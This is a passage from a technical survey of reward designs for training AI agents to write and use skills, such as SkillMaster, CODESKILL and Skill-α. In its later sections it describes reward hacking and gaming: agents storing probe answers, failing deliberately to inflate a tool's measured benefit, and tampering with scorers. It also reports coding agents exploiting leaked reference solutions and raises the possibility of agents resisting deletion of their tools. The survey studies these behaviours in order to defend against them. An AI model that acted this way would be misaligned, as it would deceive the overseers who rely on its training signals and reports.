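*Skill or Skip?* instead proposes SelSkill, a method that compares calling a skill with skipping it from the same point in a task. At points where the model is unsure what to write next, SelSkill continues the task several times, making the model call the skill in some continuations and skip it in others. Training then favours a continuation that succeeds over one that fails. If both succeed, it favours the one with fewer steps, and if both fail, SelSkill discards the comparison. The model also learns from pairs of complete attempts, one successful and one not.

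An agent that already knew ALFWorld solved 78.9 percent of tasks without skills, 75.8 percent when it first received them, and 86.7 percent after three rounds of this training. Its skill calls fell from 2.55 to 0.44 per task during the training. On BFCL, a benchmark of conversations that require several function calls, a different model improved from 18.5 to 24.2 percent while its skill calls rose from 0.73 to 1.01. The method can therefore teach an agent to use skills more or less often, depending on the tasks.

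*CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar comparison with a bonus for using skills. The system first searches successful attempts for common sequences of two to six tool calls, such as listing a folder and then reading a file. It turns the most frequent ones into skills that the agent can call in one step. The agent does not make these skills itself, so the reward only has to teach it when to use them.

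CIPO limits its bonus for using skills in several ways. A skill earns credit only if it contains tools that also appear in a reference solution to the task. The agent loses points for calling an irrelevant skill or the same skill repeatedly, and the total bonus is capped. Li and colleagues say the cap prevents a collapse in which the agent calls skills only for the reward. They report no run without the cap, so it is unclear whether the collapse would have happened.

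For the comparison, CIPO finds the first point in an attempt where the agent could have chosen differently. If the agent called a skill, the system goes back and calls only the first tool in that skill. If the agent called a single tool, the system tries a skill that contains it. The agent then finishes the task from there, and CIPO calculates

c = 0.15 × (reward of the alternative − reward of the original)

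The system limits c to between −0.1 and 0.1, then adds it to the alternative's reward and subtracts it from the original's. For example, if the alternative scores 0.4 more, its reward rises by 0.06 and the original's falls by 0.06.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of this method with two small models on three benchmarks. A language model judged whether the agent had completed each task and counted partial completion as success. The match column shows how closely the agent's tool calls followed the reference solution, from 0 to 100.

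| Training | Match with the reference | Tasks at least partly completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, with skills | 36.05 | 22.91% |
| GRPO without skills | 38.92 | 26.74% |
| GRPO with skills | 41.20 | 29.30% |
| CIPO without the adjustment c | 43.25 | 31.65% |
| CIPO | 48.23 | 36.48% |

CIPO's task completion score was 7.2 points higher than that of GRPO with skills. Removing the adjustment reduced this lead by 4.8 points. CIPO also led when tasks earned no partial credit, scoring 27.68 percent against 21.40 percent. On one benchmark that automatically checks the final result, CIPO scored 25.17 percent and GRPO with skills scored 17.67 percent.

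The comparison partly depends on the bonus for use, because both rewards in the formula for c include that bonus. If two attempts complete a task equally well but only one earns a bonus for a skill, c favours the attempt with the skill. The cap on the bonus and the small size of c limit this effect. A comparison based only on task results and effort would avoid it.

CIPO also needs a reference solution for each training task to decide which skills are relevant, while SelSkill needs only a test of whether the agent succeeded. Both methods need extra runs that start from the middle of a task. These are easy to do in a simulation but may be impossible on a live website or after an agent has sent an email.

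### Credit by association

Another approach keeps a running score for each skill, based on the tasks in which it appears. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to choose skills, use them and write new ones. Each skill is a written strategy with a description of when it applies. For a new task, the model writes a search query, ranks the skills it finds and follows the top one. If it solves the task, it adds a new skill to the library.

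After each attempt, Skill1 updates the score U of every skill that the search returned:

new U = (1 − α) × old U + α × r

Here r is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it did not, and α sets how quickly the score changes. With α = 0.1, a success raises a score of 0.60 to 0.64 and a failure lowers it to 0.54. The model receives a higher reward when its ranking of skills agrees with these scores.

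A skill gets credit by association when the agent succeeds, even if the agent followed a different skill and never used this one. Shi and colleagues do this deliberately, because they treat appearing in the same search as evidence that a skill is relevant to the same kind of task. But two skills that have the same score and always appear together will keep identical scores, even if one is excellent and the other is useless.

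Easy tasks can inflate a skill's score. If a skill appears only in tasks that the agent solves 95 percent of the time with or without it, its score will approach 0.95. A skill that raises the success rate on hard tasks from 20 to 60 percent is more useful, but its score will approach only 0.60. Skills from the same search have often appeared in similar tasks, so comparing only those skills reduces this bias but does not remove it.

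A broad description could make the bias worse. If a skill's description matches many easy tasks, the skill will share the credit for many successes it did not cause. When the library is full, Skill1 deletes the skill with the lowest value of U × log n, where n is the number of times the agent has selected it. A vague skill that the agent selects often would therefore tend to survive. Shi and colleagues do not report this problem. In their results, almost twice as many skills were in frequent use after training as in a version without trained selection and writing.

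The reward for writing a new skill does not measure later use at all. It is

reward = r − highest U among the skills that the search returned

If the best of those skills has a score of 0.9, a success earns 0.1 and a failure earns −0.9. The idea is that a new skill is worth more when the agent succeeds at something the library did not already cover well. But the agent receives this reward before anyone has used the new skill, so a vague summary of a successful attempt earns as much as a precise one.

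Skill1 works well despite these weaknesses. It solved 97.5 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.9 percent for a version without a library. It solved 94.0 percent without the reward for ranking skills and 94.9 percent without the reward for writing them. A biased score can still be useful if better skills usually get higher scores. These results do not show how many high-scoring skills made a difference.

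*Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* measures how large this kind of bias can be by comparing runs of the same tasks with and without a relevant skill. Of 240 logic and medical-calculation tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 204 both ways, 23 only with the skill and 7 only without it, and failed 6 both ways. Counting only the runs with the skill would give 227 successes, or 94.6 percent, although the model also solved 204 of those tasks without it.

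The paper compares this figure with a score based on both runs, in which 50 percent means that the skills caused as many successes as failures:

score = ½ + ½ × (23 − 7)/240 = 53.3 percent

The researchers then used each kind of record to decide when to load a skill in 160 new tasks. The agent loaded a skill in 99.4 percent of tasks with the record of successes alone, and in 26.3 percent with the paired results. It solved 91.3 percent of the tasks either way, but loading a skill every time would have used about 1,820 tokens per task instead of 1,190.

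## Training rewards for measured improvement

A bonus for reuse can reward an agent for a tool that did not affect the results. To avoid this, a training system can reward the measured improvement instead. When an agent proposes a tool, the system runs a few probe tasks, used only to score the tool, both with and without it. The difference in results becomes the agent's reward. This is a small library ablation that runs during training.

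### How SkillMaster scores an edit

*SkillMaster* describes an agent with a library of short written skills. The agent attempts a task with the relevant skills in its prompt, then reviews the attempt and either proposes a new skill, updates an existing one or leaves the library alone. In one ALFWorld task, a stored skill included an instruction to put an apple in the microwave before heating it. Heating worked only while the agent was holding the apple, so the agent corrected the skill.

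When the agent proposes or updates a skill, the system chooses four probe tasks from the same family as the current task, such as other tasks that involve heating an object. It runs each probe with the old library and again with the edited one. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores

score = 1 + (M − steps)/M

where M is the maximum number of steps. The reward for the edit is

reward = average change in score + 0.3 × (probes improved − probes worsened)/4

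The second term makes the reward depend less on a large change in a single probe. With a limit of 50 steps, the four probes might turn out like this:

| Probe | Old library | Edited library | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Succeeds in 20 steps | 0 → 1.6, or +1.6 |
| 2 | Succeeds in 30 steps | Succeeds in 20 steps | 1.4 → 1.6, or +0.2 |
| 3 | Succeeds in 25 steps | Succeeds in 25 steps | 0 |
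| 4 | Succeeds in 20 steps | Succeeds in 30 steps | 1.6 → 1.4, or −0.2 |

The average change is 1.6/4, or 0.4. Two probes improved and one got worse, which adds 0.3 × 1/4, or 0.075, for a reward of 0.475. The second and fourth probes cancel out, so the whole reward comes from the one failure that became a success. Saving time adds much less. On one real probe, the corrected microwave skill cut heating from 8 steps to 2, which would add only 0.12 to that probe's score.

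During training, the system keeps an edit only if this reward is above zero. The agent also gets a small bonus for a correctly formatted edit and a penalty for a malformed one. Rewards for edits and for solving tasks have different scales, so the system compares each reward only with others of the same kind. After training, the system runs no probes and stores every valid edit.

### What SkillMaster gained

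The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GRPO with a review after each task, but no edits | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with a fixed library | 92.2 | 75.8 |
| SkillMaster | 98.7 | 82.0 |

The system in the third row is the fairest comparison because it starts from the same fine-tuned model and skills as SkillMaster. SkillMaster beat it by 6.5 points on ALFWorld and 6.2 on WebShop. On questions that require searching for information, SkillMaster scored 48.0 percent and the best earlier system scored 47.1.

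Removing the reward for measured improvement lowered success on both ALFWorld and WebShop. Choosing probes at random was also consistently worse than choosing them from the same family. Leaving out the initial fine-tuning on a stronger model's examples lowered success the most.

The skills that passed the probe tests seem to contribute little to the final result. The ALFWorld library grew from 58 to 118 skills during training. With the original library restored before the test, the trained agent still solved 98.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks, and its success on WebShop rose to 84.7 percent. The gain must therefore come mostly from what the model learned, which may include how to write better skills, since it could still edit the library during the test.

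Another WebShop test gives some evidence that the model learned this. The trained agent solved 65.6 percent of tasks with no skills, 71.9 percent when it started with an empty library and could write its own skills, and 85.2 percent when it had the original skills and could edit them.

The probes raised the average time for a training step from 12.1 to 16.0 minutes, or 31.9 percent. Each edit needs eight extra runs, but the agent rarely made edits, which fell from 18.8 percent of its decisions early in training to 2.3 percent later. The method would need much more compute if an agent proposed a tool after every task.

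### Separating the maker from the user

In SkillMaster, the same model writes and uses the skills. *CODESKILL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. A small model writes skills from records of coding agents' work, and a larger model uses them. The larger model is frozen, meaning that training never changes it.

CODESKILL finds its probe by reverse retrieval. Instead of searching the library for a skill that suits a task, it searches a pool of training tasks for ones that suit the new skill, then picks one of the closest matches. The user attempts this task once with the skill. Subtracting its average score in four earlier attempts without the skill gives the measured improvement, E. The reward is

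reward = 0.25 × Q + A × E

A language model scores the skill's quality, Q, from 0 to 1, based on criteria such as whether the skill is specific and reusable. The same model scores how closely the user followed the skill, A, also from 0 to 1.

If the user solves the task in two of four attempts without the skill and then succeeds with it, E is 0.5. With Q at 0.8 and A at 0.9, the reward is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. If the user instead fails with the skill, E is −0.5 and the reward is −0.25.

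The quality score gives the maker some feedback even when the probe result doesn't change, but it also rewards skills that only look useful. The factor A could also bias the reward. Suppose a skill has no effect and the user succeeds 60 percent of the time, so E is 0.4 after a success and −0.6 after a failure, which average to zero. If the judge tends to give A a value of 0.9 after successes and 0.6 after failures, the average of A × E is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.07, so the useless skill would earn a positive reward on average. This is a possible weakness of the formula, and there is no evidence that it occurred.

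CODESKILL raised the frozen user's average success rate on software tasks from 29.3 to 40.4 percent. The rate was 34.5 percent after fine-tuning alone, so reinforcement learning with the reward added about 6 points. Li and colleagues also gave skills from the same maker to GPT-5.4-mini, which was not used in the probe runs. Its average rose from 21.8 percent without skills to 31.6 percent, so the benefit was not limited to the frozen user. These results do not separate the effect of the probes from that of the quality score.

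*Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests the probe reward more directly. Its system, Skill-α, builds a skill by reading documents or records of past attempts a piece at a time. After each piece, it can add to the skill, correct it, merge or delete parts, or leave it unchanged. A fixed user, GPT-4o, then answers the same query twice, once with the old skill and once with the edited one. The maker never sees this query.

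Shen and colleagues give the maker a "rollback reward." The reward for an edit is 1 if it leads to a higher score than the old skill, and 0 otherwise. The system generates eight possible decisions at each point for comparison. The reward for leaving the skill unchanged is 1 only if none of the other decisions leads to a higher score than the old skill.

The table compares this reward with one equal to the edited skill's own score. The tests cover questions about unfamiliar material (CL-Bench), changes to spreadsheets and simulated customer service (tau2-bench). All figures are percentages of tasks solved:

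| Training of the maker | CL-Bench | SpreadsheetBench | tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 8.6 | 18.0 | 33.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 3.5 | 15.5 | 44.2 |
| Reward equal to the edited skill's score | 3.7 | 17.0 | 46.7 |
| Rollback reward | 10.4 | 27.5 | 55.8 |

Rewarding the edited skill's score did hardly better than fine-tuning alone, while the rollback reward helped on all three tests. The difference must come from how the rollback reward treats edits that bring no improvement, not from subtraction alone. GRPO already compares the eight decisions with one another, so subtracting the same old score from each would change nothing. With the simpler reward, the maker mostly learned to leave the skill alone, probably because that was safe whenever the old skill already worked.

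Skill-α's skills also helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 70.8 percent of the customer-service tasks with them and 63.3 percent without. On BFCL, which was not used in training, the average gain was 1.0 point for GPT-4o and 4.0 points for Claude.

### Which tasks to use as probes

The choice of probes can greatly change a tool's reward. If we ignore speed and assume enough probes to remove the effect of chance, SkillMaster's formula gives each of the three invented tools a reward of 1.3 times the change in the success rate. With probes drawn from the 100 fresh tasks, the parser's reward is 1.3 × 0.08, or about 0.10, and the rewards for the wrapper and the answer table are zero.

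With only four probes, this signal is easy to miss. Only 12 of the 100 fresh tasks involve a messy invoice, so there is a 59 percent chance that none of the four probes involves one. If all four do, the parser's average reward is 1.3 × 8/12, or 0.87. This helps explain why SkillMaster did better with probes from the same family.

But probes that suit the tool measure only how much it helps when it is needed, not how often it is needed. A parser for a format that appears once a year would also earn 0.87. To estimate the value, over all the company's tasks, of the parser that 12 percent of them need, the system would have to multiply 0.87 by 0.12, which gives about 0.10 again. None of the reward formulas in SkillMaster, CODESKILL or Skill-α includes this step.

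### When there is no trusted test

All these rewards need a reliable way to score the probes. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) deals with tasks for which the agent has no such test. The system reads the task, looks up documentation and writes a skill. A separate model session then writes tests from facts it can check independently, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. The system revises the skill until it passes these tests, for up to three rounds. A leakage barrier hides the real tests and answers from the system, and a filter removes web searches that might lead to them.

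OpenSkill uses these tests to revise skills, not to train a model. Its skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on SkillsBench from 25.5 to 43.6 percent, close to the 44.5 percent the model reached with human-written skills. The system wrote each skill for the task it was about to attempt, so these results do not measure transfer to new tasks.

The generated tests predicted the real results poorly. They agreed with the real tests in 60.7 percent of 84 cases, while always predicting failure would have been right in 51.2 percent. Only 57 percent of the skills that passed the generated tests led to success on the real ones.

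Relying on such tests too heavily can make a skill worse. On SocialMaze, a set of social reasoning problems, Opus 4.6 scored 81.6 percent without skills and 82.7 percent with skills revised for up to three rounds. The score fell to 79.9 percent when Yan and colleagues allowed up to five rounds, and to 78.0 percent with up to ten. They attribute the decline to overfitting, as the skills became better suited to the generated tests than to the real task. Reinforcement learning would probably make this worse, because it would optimize against the tests over many more attempts.

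### How often a useless tool passes

Even with a perfect test, a useless tool can pass by luck. Suppose an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time with or without a tool, every run is independent, and speed doesn't count. On any one probe, there is a 24 percent chance (0.4 × 0.6) that the run without the tool fails and the run with it succeeds, so the tool appears to help. It appears to do harm equally often, and the two runs have the same result in the other 52 percent of cases.

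Under SkillMaster's rule, the tool passes if more probes improve than get worse. Since gains and losses are equally likely, the probability is

P(pass) = ½ × [1 − P(equal numbers of gains and losses)]

With four probes, the probability of equal numbers is

0.52⁴ + 12 × 0.24² × 0.52² + 6 × 0.24⁴ ≈ 0.28

The useless tool therefore passes about 36 percent of the time. More probes make an exact tie less likely, so the probability of passing rises towards one half. Including speed in the score also makes ties rare, which brings the probability close to one half even with four probes.

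More probes help only if the rule also requires a margin, meaning a gain of at least a certain size. The table compares a useless tool with one that raises the success rate from 60 to 80 percent:

| Rule for keeping a tool | Useless tool kept | Useful tool kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 probes, any net gain | 36% | 60% |
| 4 probes, net gain of at least 2 | 14% | 29% |
| 100 probes, any net gain | 47% | Over 99% |
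| 100 probes, net gain of at least 10 | 9% | 95% |

With four probes, a margin rejects most useless tools but also most useful ones. With 100 probes, it separates useful tools from useless ones well, but each proposed tool requires 200 runs.

Chance errors in scoring harm the library more than the reward. A useless tool's scores average to zero over many attempts, so the reward does not favour making such tools. But the system keeps only those that score well by chance. If an agent proposed 100 useless tools, a four-probe test would let about 36 into the library.

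A useless tool's rewards cancel out only if the agent loses reward when the tool scores badly. If the system raised every negative reward to zero, a useless tool would earn an average of 0.17 in this example. By comparison, a tool that raised the true success rate from 60 to 80 percent would earn 0.26 with negative rewards included. The agent would therefore have a considerable incentive to make useless tools.

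A small penalty for each proposed tool would discourage the agent from proposing useless ones. Proposing a useless tool would reduce the reward by the penalty on average, while leaving the library unchanged would incur no penalty. The penalty could reflect the tokens the agent uses to find and read the tool in later tasks. The margin would still be needed because, with four probes and no credit for speed, the smallest positive reward is 0.325, so a penalty of 0.05 would not change which tools pass.

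Skill-α's rule for unchanged skills also discourages useless edits. Suppose the old skill succeeds on 60 percent of queries, the score is either 0 or 1, and no edit changes that success rate. An edit then earns a reward only when the old skill fails and the edited one succeeds, which happens 24 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.6). Leaving the skill unchanged earns a reward 60 percent of the time, because no edit can beat the old skill when it succeeds.

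*SkillScaffold* measures how noisy these comparisons are. The researchers estimated the effect of the same skill on the same task twice, using separate runs. The two estimates pointed in opposite directions 23 percent of the time with one run per condition, and 16 percent of the time with eight. In another test, they compared four skills for each task, and even after 40 runs per task, all four had the same measured effect in 45 percent of cases.

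### A user that keeps improving

A tool's reward can also go out of date, because a skill's benefit tends to shrink and then turn negative as the agent using it improves. In *SkillScaffold*'s tests, even the best available skill gave little or no benefit on tasks the agent had mastered.

SkillMaster scores a skill only when the agent proposes or updates it, and the agent cannot delete skills. A system could instead repeat the test as the agent using the skills improves, and remove skills that no longer help. This would take more compute, and each repeated test could reject a good skill by chance.

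SkillScaffold estimates a skill's effect with less computation because it needs no new attempts at the task. The agent first attempts a task four times without skills. The same model then writes four candidate skills based on these attempts. For each candidate, the system calculates how likely the model would have been to produce the text of those attempts if the skill had been in its prompt.

If some of the attempts succeeded and some failed, the estimate is

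utility = ½ × (average change for successful attempts) − ½ × (average change for failed attempts)

Each change is how much the skill raises or lowers the average log-probability of a token. A skill scores well if it makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The system uses the best candidate only if its score is positive.

In separate runs to check these estimates, the agent succeeded 61.8 percent of the time without a skill and 60.1 percent with a randomly chosen one. Always using the highest-scoring candidate gave 63.0 percent, while using it only when its score was positive gave 67.6 percent. Most of the gain came from using no skill when no candidate had a positive score.

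The agent uses these skills only during training. The estimate also comes from the same task that the skill is for. Measuring a reusable tool's value this way would require recorded attempts at other tasks, and those attempts would provide little evidence about a method the agent had never tried.

### Ways to inflate the difference

An agent can raise a measured difference without making a better tool. The table lists five ways it could do so:

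| Method | Defence | Cost of the defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing answers to the probes | Use fresh probes | A steady supply of new tasks | Documented use of leaked answers in other agent training; inferred for probe rewards |
| Doing worse without the tool | Use a frozen or independent user | Another model to run, which may differ from the eventual user | Documented reliance on skills; deliberate failure is inferred |
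| Tampering with the scorer | Run the scorer where the tool cannot reach it | More engineering and tighter limits on tools | Inferred |
| Making tools that suit only the probe family | Add probes from other families | More runs and a weaker signal | Inferred |
| Splitting one improvement into several edits | Pay only for the average change | One lucky probe has more influence | Inferred |

If the probes came from the 30 practised tasks, the answer table would earn a reward of 1.3 × 12/30, or 0.52, by storing answers, while the parser would earn 0.13. With fresh probes, the answer table would earn nothing.

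Agents use leaked answers when they find them. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which coding agents found copies of reference solutions in build folders and package caches. In one early run, agents used such copies in 12.3 percent of all attempts at one type of coding task, and in 42.8 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. These agents had no tool library, but an agent with one could store a solution after finding it once.

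SkillMaster draws its probes from tasks other than the current one and instructs the agent not to store details of particular tasks. But the current task alone determines which probes are chosen, so the same task always gets the same four. Changing the probes when a task repeats would make stored answers less useful. Attempts that GRPO compares with each other should still share the same probes, or some edits would score higher only because their probes were easier.

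When the same model makes and uses a tool, it could make the tool look better by failing the probes it attempts without it. SkillMaster applies its reward for edits only to the text in which the agent edits the library, so training does not directly reinforce failure on the probes. A model that understood this setup might still fail on purpose, but none of these papers reports this.

A model can also come to rely on skills unintentionally, which inflates the difference in the same way. *SkillScaffold* reports results for Evolving-RL, another system that trains with skills. On WebShop, its agent solved 41.8 percent of tasks with skills and 27.7 percent without them, an apparent benefit of 14.1 points. But an agent trained with GRPO and no skills solved 36.5 percent, so the advantage over ordinary training was only 5.3 points. This did not happen on ALFWorld, where Evolving-RL's agent did slightly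 better without its skills.

A frozen user prevents this, because its performance without the tool cannot fall during training. But its needs also stay the same, so the maker may learn to write tools that a better user would not need. CODESKILL's results with a second user reduce this concern somewhat, but that user was weaker than the frozen one on these tasks.

Tampering is a greater risk when the tool is a program, because the probe runs execute it and it could change a test file or write a false result. Zhang and colleagues protected their test files against this. They also found that a language-model judge had been too lenient on invalid tool calls, which contributed to a collapse in training. CODESKILL depends on a language model for both Q and A, so its maker might learn to write skills that the judge scores highly whether or not they are useful.

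Probes from a single family cannot show whether a tool causes harm on other tasks. A skill with the instruction to heat every kitchen object would do well on heating tasks and waste time on others. Adding probes from unrelated families would reveal the harm, but SkillMaster's results with random probes suggest such probes detect benefits poorly. A system could score benefits on related probes and use the unrelated ones only to check for harm.

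Splitting an improvement into several edits can raise the total reward because each edit earns the second term in SkillMaster's formula. With a 50-step limit, one edit that saves five steps on all four probes earns 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.4. Five edits that save one step each earn 0.02 + 0.3, or 0.32 apiece, for a total of 1.6. But the agent can make only one edit after each task, and a larger improvement earns more for that edit, so splitting would help only if the agent were trying to maximize its total reward over several tasks.

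### Paying when the agent makes the tool

SAGE, which rewards observed reuse, cannot calculate the reward for an agent's first task until the agent has finished the second. A system can instead base the reward on probes, which stand in for future tasks, and give it as soon as the agent has made the tool.

Setting the reward for a tool when the agent makes it removes one incentive for the agent to pursue long-term aims, because later use of the tool can't change that reward. If the reward did depend on later use, the agent could increase its reward by steering people towards tasks that suit its tools, or by preventing someone from deleting them.

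The timing of the reward does not determine what the model learns to aim for. An agent might write good tools because it has learned to do each edit well, or because it has developed a lasting goal of succeeding at later tasks. Either would earn the same reward on the probes, and none of these papers tests which one its training produces.

An edit can also still affect later training even if the agent is rewarded for it when it is made. In SkillMaster, an accepted skill stays in the library and affects later attempts, and the rewards for those attempts change the same model. A stricter design would score each edit and then restore the original library. The agent would get the same kind of feedback but would never practise with a growing library. SkillMaster's agent did almost as well on ALFWorld when tested with its original library, but it had trained with a growing one, so this result does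 not show how well the stricter design would work.
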